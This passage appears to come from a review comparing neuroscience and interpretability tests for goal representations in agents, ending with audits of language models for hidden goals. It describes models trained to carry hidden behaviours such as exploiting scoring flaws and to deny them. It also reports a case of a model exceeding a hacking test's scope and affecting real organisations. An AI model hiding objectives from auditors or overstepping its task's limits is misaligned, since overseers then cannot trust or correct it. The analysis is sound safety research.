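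One experiment in mice has come fairly close. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* labelled hippocampal neurons that were active while infant mice learned the location of an escape hole. When the mice were adults, the researchers activated these neurons with light for three minutes and then let the mice search for the hole. The mice spent significantly more time around its old location than in two other parts of the maze, but not significantly more than in a third. Each mouse had learned only one location, so the light may have revived a general memory of the maze, leading the mouse to do the only thing it had learned to do there. Testing mice that had learned two escape holes, with a separate set of labelled neurons for each, would be much better.

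The brain may also not adopt the pattern that the experimenter imposes. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, activated labelled memory neurons in mice while recording from the hippocampus. Labelled and unlabelled neurons both changed their firing, but place fields stayed where they were and pairs of neurons kept their usual relationships. The network apparently responded to the stimulation with its own normal patterns. Experimenters therefore need to record during stimulation to know what activity it produced.

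In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), rats reached arbitrary goals in a virtual arena by activating hippocampal patterns for distant places. A computer read the patterns and moved the rat accordingly. The experiment shows that rats can produce such patterns in order to reach a goal, but it does not show that the patterns would make a rat go anywhere without the computer. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can think of a distant place without going there. Rats may be able to do so too.

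Most of these obstacles disappear in an artificial network. In an activation swap, a researcher copies activations from a run toward the left corner into a run toward the right corner. The swap changes every targeted unit, whereas in an animal the virus can miss some neurons or the light can be too dim to affect them. An agent with frozen weights also can't learn from the intervention. And because an agent, unlike a rat, can repeat a run exactly, the researcher can run the same maze from the same starting state with and without the swap, so any difference in behaviour must come from the copied activations.

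The result of a swap can still be misleading. Copying an entire layer also copies the agent's position and next move, so the agent may go left only because the command to turn left was copied too. Copying a few units avoids some of this, but it can produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally, and the agent's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. A rat on the dark track has to remember its destination once it has set off, whereas many maze agents have no memory and see the whole maze at every step. Such an agent will recompute its goal from the pixels one step after the swap, so the investigator has to repeat the swap at every step to find out where it leads the agent.

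## Goal-related activations in maze and puzzle agents

The maze agent that might be pursuing either the cheese or the corner is a real one, trained by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched the agent's network for activations that represent its goals. They found some that track the cheese's location, and changing these often sent the agent somewhere else. But the agent can see the cheese throughout the run, so these activations may only mark a visible object, whether or not the agent is heading for it.

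### When the agent goes to the cheese

The agent sees the maze from above as a 64 × 64 pixel image and moves one square at a time. During training it earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image. It has no memory, so the probability of each move depends only on the current image.

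In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. The agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes headed for the top right corner, and sometimes reached neither. To find out what made the difference, Mini and colleagues used mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the corner. Of 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training area. A regression on three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy on held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line.

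Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They also think that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, because the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese seemed to matter in addition to the number of steps. An agent that only maximised its discounted reward would be sensitive only to the steps. The evidence for this trigger is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 networks with training areas of different sizes, the straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one. The distance between the cheese and the corner matters much more, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

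### Swapping the channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values lay at the cheese's location and moved when the researchers moved the cheese. They did not use a decoder or compare the result with chance.

They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the values of these 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's behaviour, even if the walls differ. At the decision squares of 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places.

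The gap shows that the network uses the cheese location encoded in these channels, but the 40% is hard to interpret by itself. Many pairs of cheese locations require the same move at the decision square, so even a perfect swap would change the move in far fewer than 100% of cases. Moving the cheese in the image and counting how often the move changes would provide a ceiling. The 40% also includes moves that didn't lead toward the copied location.

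Judging by the 11%, the channels seem to carry something besides the cheese's location. In another analysis, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Swapping in the cheese channels' activations from another maze changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese in that maze was at a random location, and by 0.88% when it was at the same location. About 70% of the effect therefore did not depend on the cheese's location. For 11 other channels, picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so a different cheese location increased the effect only in the cheese channels.

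### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues tried to steer the agent to a chosen square by holding one activation in channel 55, at the grid position corresponding to that square, at +5.5 throughout the run. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze. The agent often walked to the chosen part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations.

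They scored this redirection by the probability that the agent makes every correct move along the shortest path, adjusted for the length of the path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i of n. With the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If a square is ten steps away, the agent walks straight there only 1.3% of the time when the square's score is 0.647, and 2.6% of the time when it is 0.695. The agent may still get there after a few wrong moves, but the score doesn't count those routes.

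Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits that track the cheese. They may well be right, but a single large number only crudely imitates what the channels normally contain, and a better imitation might have reduced the difference.

Redirection worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path between the start (bottom left) and the top right corner. When the researchers copied the channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. The unedited agent also rarely goes to squares far from that path, and the edits made it more likely to reach the target square at every distance.

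### A goal or an object in view

Several of the interventions suggest that the channels represent where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there.

When Mini and colleagues copied the channels from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the agent tended to ignore the copied location, as it does real cheese that far away. They also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese minus its activations without it. Subtracting this vector throughout the run made moves toward the cheese much less likely, and in most of the mazes they show, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The subtraction apparently acts like removing the cheese from one spot and leaves the general tendency to seek cheese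 intact. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the network has already detected the cheese. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent go to the cheese more often.

One could reply that in such a simple network, a goal just is a signal that marks a place and draws the agent toward it. The cheese channels do contribute to the pursuit of cheese in this sense. But a representation of the current goal should no longer indicate the cheese when the agent heads for the corner. These runs are the agent's error trials, and they could distinguish three possibilities:

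| What the channels carry | Agent heads for the cheese | Agent heads for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the cheese | High values at the cheese | Equally high values at the cheese |
| Location of the cheese, weighted by its pull | High values at the cheese | Lower values at the cheese |
| Location of the current goal | High values at the cheese | High values at the corner |

Mini and colleagues don't report this comparison. The agent has no memory and samples its moves from a probability distribution, so from the same decision square in the same maze, it may go to the cheese on one run and to the corner on the next, with identical activations before the move. The comparison therefore has to be between mazes where the agent strongly favours the cheese and mazes where it strongly favours the corner. The cheese must also be in the same place in both, since its location affects the choice.

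The simplest way to do this would be to move some walls to make the path to the cheese much longer, without moving the agent or the cheese. Mini and colleagues show a similar pair of mazes, in which the straight-line distances match but the longer path makes the agent far less likely to go to the cheese. Comparing the 11 channels in such pairs would be easy. Another option is a maze with two visible objects, like those of Brown and Young. If a channel marks the rejected object as strongly as the preferred one, it is probably just marking objects.

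Much less is known about how the network represents the corner, if it does at all. Mini and colleagues built a vector from a pair of mazes that differ in whether a path reaches the extreme top right. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Since the mazes differ in their walls, the vector may just make the network respond as if there were an open path to the corner. The agent may not need to represent the corner, because a general tendency to go up and right would have brought it close to the cheese in every training maze.

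Measured against the rodent experiments, the evidence on the cheese channels looks like this:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that separates the possible goals | Done, at decision squares |
| Activity that moves with the cheese | Found, but judged by eye |
| Comparison with a decoder on the raw pixels | Missing |
| Activity on runs to the corner | Missing |
| Different reward for the same destination | Missing, since cheese always earned 10 |
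| Effect of swapping the activity | Found, with random channels as a control |
| Sending the agent to a chosen place | Partly successful |

Interventions have revealed more about this agent than decoding tests have, whereas neuroscientists usually learn more from decoding. The agent's behaviour clearly depends on these channels, but nobody has shown that they represent its current goal.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

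Sokoban agents offer a better chance of separating what an agent intends from what it observes. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has a memory made up of three recurrent layers, which update three times before every move.

For each square, their probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets. These paths and routes describe a plan, which is a sequence of future moves. A plan differs from a goal, which specifies only where a box should end up, and from a map, which specifies where things are. A plan can imply a goal,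 because each box's route has an endpoint.

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the decoded plans became better at predicting the agent's later moves. The board didn't change during the wait, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation. In some levels, the decoded route of a box first led to one target and then switched to another. This is the closest thing in the study to a change of current goal, but the researchers give examples without counting how often it happens.

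To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the direction in activation space that a probe uses for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the desired first move. The agent had to complete the rest of the long route without help. Depending on the layer, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

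The gap is large, but the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate levels would. The random vectors probably did as well as they did because the long route was the only alternative, so anything that steered the agent away from the short route could send it along the long one.

The main limitation of this experiment as a test for goals is that both routes lead to the same place. The experiment changes only how the agent or box gets there, so the manipulated activity may encode routes, as most place cells did in the maze of Grieves and colleagues. A level with one box and two equally distant targets would be more informative. The researchers could change the part of the plan near one target and check whether the box goes to the other.

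### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another agent with the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. In one channel, for instance, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box down from there. They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which hold future moves of the agent or the boxes. Another eight hold only the next move, and eight mark objects, mainly the targets. They could not interpret the other 21.

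Some path channels represent more than the next move. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, certain channels represent the second push well before the first one happens. Once the first box has passed, other channels represent the second push instead.

The researchers then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the stored contents of the 37 other channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased those of 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The Sokoban agent therefore depends on a plan that it carries from step to step, unlike the cheese agent, which keeps nothing from one image to the next.

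Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move by editing different groups of channels:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Paths of the agent | 53.2% |

The channels that are most effective to edit are the least like a goal. They work much like a motor command, so editing them changes the next move almost by definition. Ranking channels by intervention success would therefore put those closest to the output first, whatever they represent. The channels for the agent's path scored low partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and those channels matter only when it isn't.

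The channels that mark the targets correspond to the cheese channels. The network builds its plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, so it uses the target locations. But the targets are visible and all four need a box, so these channels can't show which target the agent is currently working on. Writing a false target into them and checking whether a path forms to that square would test whether they can set a destination. The intervention scores reported above don't test this, because they all concern moves.

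The basic findings seem to hold beyond one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels in four other networks they trained independently. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied Bush's probes to new Sokoban agents that update only once per move. An agent with four layers had a more complete plan at first, but one with two layers caught up over the next few moves and performed almost equally well. They decoded these plans but did not alter them. The result is still useful for finding goals in recurrent agents, because a decoder applied only at the first step could miss something the network works out a few steps later.

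In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms plans, but withheld Bush's findings and internet access. The group recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings over three runs. It did better at probing than at interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. The language models behind the group may have encountered Bush's 2025 paper in training, so this isn't a fully independent replication. But recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings. Du and Chung think those systems failed largely because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on.

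### A map in foraging agents

A foraging agent has to choose its own destinations, so it resembles a wild rat more than a maze-solving agent does. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in a world of 96 × 96 squares, where each agent sees only the nearest 9 × 11. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The food in a patch runs out, so the agent has to leave and later return to that patch or to another one it remembers.

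The researchers first analysed the agents' behaviour, as one would with an animal. A regression on the agents' choices showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more food, and avoided patches where they had met predators. The researchers then trained a linear decoder on the network's 512 memory units. It could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, better than a chance level based on how far agents typically move.

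Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the prediction of future positions as evidence of planning, but the result may have a simpler explanation. Current position alone gives some indication of where an agent will go next, even if the network represents no destination. An agent at the eastern edge can only stay there or go west, and these agents often returned to their starting point. A decoder given only the agent's current position and direction of movement would show how much of the result this explains.

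The position signal also depended on an extra training task. Most of the agents learned to report their own position as well as to earn reward. Without the extra task, decoding was no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. Reward alone doesn't seem to have produced a readable map here, but having one seems to have helped.

The representation Simmons-Edler and colleagues found is best described as a map, with some information about the path. To look for a goal representation, one could label each trip in their behavioural data by the patch where it ended, then try to decode that patch from the agent's activity at moments when its position and direction of movement are the same across trips. The next step would be to alter that activity in a trained agent. Removing the position task is not a substitute, because it changes everything the agent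 learns.

### Subgoals in sequence models

The best candidate for a goal representation comes from networks that learned only to predict what other agents do. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained these networks on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some experts moved through a grid, while others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The networks received the experts' observations and actions, but no rewards or information about which colours the expert was supposed to visit.

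In the grid world, linear probes could still decode the expert's current subgoal from the network's activations, and their confidence rose as the expert moved toward it. This would be expected if the network infers the goal from behaviour. But the subgoal is also correlated with the expert's recent movements, so the probes could be partly relying on those. The coloured locations varied between tasks, which at least rules out a code for one fixed place or direction.

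The intervention is more convincing. For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate controller, a matrix U that modifies the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

They left the network unchanged. They then let it choose the actions while they switched on the controllers one after another, in new orders and in longer sequences than before. The agents completed these tasks at a high rate. A controller for a given subgoal therefore works in different layouts and after different previous subgoals, which a fixed sequence of turns could not do. A close parallel would be the hypothetical rat that runs to well 6 from any starting point whenever it receives the pattern for that well.

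The parallel is inexact because the experimenters would have recorded the rat's pattern from its own brain, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controllers on examples of the desired behaviour. The controllers' success shows that a simple change to the activations can make the network pursue a chosen subgoal, but not that the network normally uses the same activity to pursue it. Copying activations from a run toward one colour into a run toward another would test this more directly. In another experiment, a second network learned to produce such controllers without any subgoal labels, and kept each one active for many steps before switching to the next. The division into subgoals therefore doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' labels.

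Probes could read the subgoal from the middle of the network through to the last layer, but controllers worked best near the middle. By the last layers, the network has probably already converted the subgoal into the next action, so changing the subgoal there comes too late. A researcher who picked the layer with the most accurate probe could easily intervene in the wrong place and conclude that the network doesn't use its subgoal.

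## Language-model agents and goals that are not known in advance

Language-model agents usually receive their goal as text, so a researcher can change it by editing a sentence. But the goal is then part of the agent's input, and a decoder can find it there whether or not the agent acts on it. Auditors of deployed models have a different problem, because they worry about goals that nobody wrote down.

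### A language model in a text maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each square was one character of text, with A for the agent and G for the goal. They prompted the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model received the current maze and wrote out brief reasoning.

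The 300 mazes ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floor to a dense maze without loops. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed each maze, and swapped its start and goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to performance, and they conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But their test may be unable to detect whether the agent depends on such features. Suppose the agent is biased toward the right, so it does well when the goal is on the right and badly when the goal is on the left. Reflection makes the easy mazes hard and the hard ones easy. If the goals lie equally often on both sides, average performance stays the same however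 strong the bias is. It would be better to measure the absolute change in performance between each maze and its altered version, and compare that with the change between two sets of runs in the same maze.

### The useless key

Three further mazes contained a key. In one, the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal, and the agent succeeded every time. Another had no door, but the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves in that maze were optimal, and three quarters of the other moves went toward the key. The last maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with the key on one of them, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers also ran this maze without the key, but they don't report how often the agent took the path where the key had been, so the size of the key's effect is unclear.

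They suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A more mundane explanation is that the agent may have been responding to the prompt, which described keys and doors at length and stressed that the agent has to pick up the key before it can open a door. In that case, it was following its instructions clumsily rather than pursuing a goal that came from training and that nobody gave it. Cutting that passage from the prompt, or calling the key a leaf, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

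### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model reasoned, and again after the reasoning, just before it answered. They gave a probe these activations together with the coordinates of one square, and trained it to say whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map. Other probes estimated the distance to the goal and the agent's next moves:

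| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps | Off by 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Before the model reasoned, the map probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases and the agent's square in 72% to 100%, depending on maze size. It also gave these labels to neighbouring squares, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes. After the model reasoned, the maze was harder to decode and the next move was easier to decode, which makes sense if the model had already chosen a move.

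Those map figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. A linear probe scored only 39.1% in the 11 × 11 mazes, where the larger one scored 75.7%, and the researchers infer that the model encodes the maze nonlinearly. However, their linear probe could not have located the goal however the model encoded it. Such a probe prefers "goal" to "open floor" for a square by the amount

u·h + ax + by + c

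Here h is the activations, x and y are the square's coordinates, and u, a, b and c are weights that stay the same in every maze. Changing h changes every square's score by the same amount, so the same square scores highest in every maze. Two linear probes that predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone would be a fairer test.

The figure for five moves should also be compared with a higher chance level than the researchers' 0.1%, which assumes guessing each move at random, because paths have straight stretches. If each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time, picking one direction at random and predicting it for all five moves would be right in 6% of runs.

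### Did the agent act on the decoded map?

An agent that is mistaken about where the goal is can make a move that fits its belief but is wrong in the true maze. The researchers therefore compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, compared with about 87% in the true maze, so the decoded map predicted the agent's behaviour slightly worse than the true maze did.

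The agent's mistakes are more informative, like the rats' runs to wrong wells. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in fairly open ones. This would fit an agent heading for a misplaced goal, but the study gives no chance level, and any map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right. One could get a chance level by placing the goal in random directions from its true position, at the same distance as the decoded goal. This would hold the size of the error fixed, much as a matched shuffle holds running direction fixed.

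The researchers also allowed up to ten candidate squares each for the agent and the goal. The maps then explained more of the moves than the true maze did. This is expected because, with candidates on both sides of the agent, moves left and right can both count as correct.

The only causal test was a preliminary set of activation swaps in 7 × 7 mazes. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that no move was optimal both before and after. They then copied activations from one version of the maze into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, at least when done at the maze text or just before the answer. In 144 control swaps between mazes with the same best move, the model never changed its move.

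Neither result is much evidence about goals. Copying every layer's activity at the maze text is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze, and copying it just before the answer copies the decision. The failure of single-layer copying is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the decoded activity, because the model can still get the unedited maze from its other layers. Once it has written out its reasoning, it can usually also get its chosen move from that text. An obvious next step would be to swap a block of neighbouring layers, using only pairs of mazes that differ in the goal's position but not the agent's.

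### Reading the instruction or pursuing the goal

The prompt includes the instruction to go to G, and the maze contains one G. A probe that finds G may therefore be decoding the maze text or the instruction, and it might be just as accurate if the agent ignored both. A light similarly showed Gonzalez and Giocomo's rats where the milk was, but a language model has the instruction in its context at every step.

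Two possible destinations make it easier to separate the instruction from the pursuit. Suppose a maze contains a ruby on the left and a sapphire on the right, and a researcher trains a decoder on ordinary runs, in which the prompt names a gem and the agent goes to it. The decoder could be picking up the wording of the instruction, the gem that the instruction refers to, or the gem that the agent is pursuing. New runs would produce different outputs in each case:

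| What the decoder picks up | Told ruby, goes to sapphire | Told ruby in new words | Told "nearest gem", sapphire now nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ruby | Chance | No change |
| Gem the instruction refers to | Ruby | Ruby | Sapphire |
| Gem the agent is pursuing | Sapphire | Ruby | Sapphire |

The new words could be "the red gem" or the original sentence in Spanish. For the last column, the researcher keeps the sentence "go to the nearest gem" and moves a wall, but neither gem, so that the sapphire becomes nearer than the ruby.

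Researchers can distinguish understanding an instruction from pursuing it only in runs where the agent disobeys. These runs are the hardest to get because a good model mostly does what the prompt says. Researchers could train a copy of the model to fetch the sapphire regardless of its instructions, but the training might also change how the model represents its goals. Spontaneous lapses, such as the runs to the useless key, avoid this problem, but researchers then have to rule out misreadings, since an agent that mistakes the sapphire for the ruby is still pursuing the ruby.

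The agent's written reasoning complicates this further. Before writing it, the agent may not have chosen a gem. Afterwards, the choice is often in the text, and the decoder may be reading it from there. Training the same decoder on the reasoning text alone would show how much of its success the text explains. Runs in which the agent writes that it will fetch the ruby and then goes to the sapphire would be especially useful.

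### Looking for a goal without a list

All of these tests need somebody to name the candidate goals first, such as the ruby and the sapphire. A decoder can only choose among the labels in its training data, so the ten-well decoder could never have shown that a rat was heading for a gap in the wall. Somebody who audits a language model has no list of candidate goals to start from. Watching the model doesn't fully solve this, since several goals can fit the same behaviour.

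Researchers use auditing games to study how well auditors perform. They train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, train it not to admit this, and ask people who don't know the secret to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. A team can also play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

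Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models to stop confessing, either with examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour or with a method that also penalised confessions.

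The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool had a second AI system write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

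Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models penalised for confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse. One tool pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, but this often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

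The auditor sometimes failed to use a good clue in the activations. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that breaks activations down into simpler components found several related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one. In the maze studies, the experimenters already knew which goal to test for because they had chosen where to put the food.

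It also isn't clear that all 14 behaviours are goals. One model gets more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which may be only a habit. The model that seeks emotional attachment comes closer, but to show that attachment is its goal, one would have to check whether it changes tactics when its usual ones stop working. The benchmark scores whether the auditor can name the behaviour, and a correct name doesn't show whether the model would adapt in this way.

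### Why planted goals may be easier to find

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can count how often auditors find it, which nobody can do for a model whose goals are unknown. In *AuditBench*, though, every model had something planted in it, and the auditor always had to make ten guesses about what it was. The success rates therefore don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a model with nothing planted in it.

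Planting a goal in a model can also leave traces. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The auditor rarely noticed this until it used a tool that makes the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then invented users from Anthropic, presumably because its training conversations had been full of them, and the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A goal that emerged from months of varied training might not leave such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern, citing evidence that narrow training changes only a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations.

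In their own results, auditors' success depended strongly on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and on examples of discreet answers, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

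*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes standards for models with planted behaviours, which researchers call model organisms after the flies and mice used in biology. Such a model should show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have normal-looking text and activations on ordinary prompts. According to the paper, researchers had reported only how often the behaviour occurred for the model in Marks's audit. If that model's activations were obviously abnormal, a tool could have detected the abnormality and still be useless on a model whose behaviour was not planted.

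A planted goal also has a short description, because someone had to write it down to plant it. Unplanned goals can be messier. Brown and Young's agent mostly sought red things, so an auditor who guessed "red diamonds" would have been partly right, but would have had no answer key to measure how close the guess was. On the other hand, the trainers of these model organisms worked hard to make them secretive, while an unplanned goal may be easy to see. The maze agent's habit of heading for the top right corner became obvious once someone moved the cheese.

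Asking a model about its goals isn't a reliable way to identify them. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B introspects unreliably, and that a version with a known hidden objective may be unable to report it. In that case, even a sincere denial would not be evidence that the objective is absent. Sheshadri's models often confessed before they were trained not to, but those trained on documents about themselves may have been repeating what they had read.

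### An unplanned case

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test. The task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

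Nobody built this behaviour in deliberately, so there is no known goal against which to check an explanation of it. The model may have been pursuing the data regardless of whose systems it went through. It may instead have been pursuing the goal it was given, but mistakenly treated everything it could reach as part of the exercise. If the model receives clear evidence that a machine belongs to a stranger, the first explanation predicts that it will continue and the second that it will stop. Even then, a model that stops might do so because it treats the situation as a possible test.

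The choice between such explanations has practical consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers resulted from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that statement.

### How much confidence audits support

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It cites its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

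Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Their agreement doesn't show that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

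The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted passages, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. Inspecting the models themselves might have led to a more or less favourable judgement. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but that kind of argument may become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same.

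A simple calculation shows how little a clean audit can add. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden goal, and let s be the share of such goals that the audit finds. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the probability p that an agent has a hidden goal is 10% before an audit, and let s be the probability that the audit finds such a goal if it exists. If s is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 4.5%. If s is 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the probability falls only to 8%. Both values of s are generous because the auditor had ten guesses, and nobody knows s for unplanned goals. Repeating the audit helps only if it doesn't miss the same goals each time.

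Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

One way to estimate s for unplanned goals would be to test auditors on older models whose flaws were discovered only after release. These flaws are now known, and nobody planted them. The auditors would need to be unaware of the flaws, which is hard to guarantee for an AI auditor trained on recent text. Flaws that are easy to notice would also be overrepresented, so the test would probably make the auditors look better than they are.

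## Running the tests on a trained network

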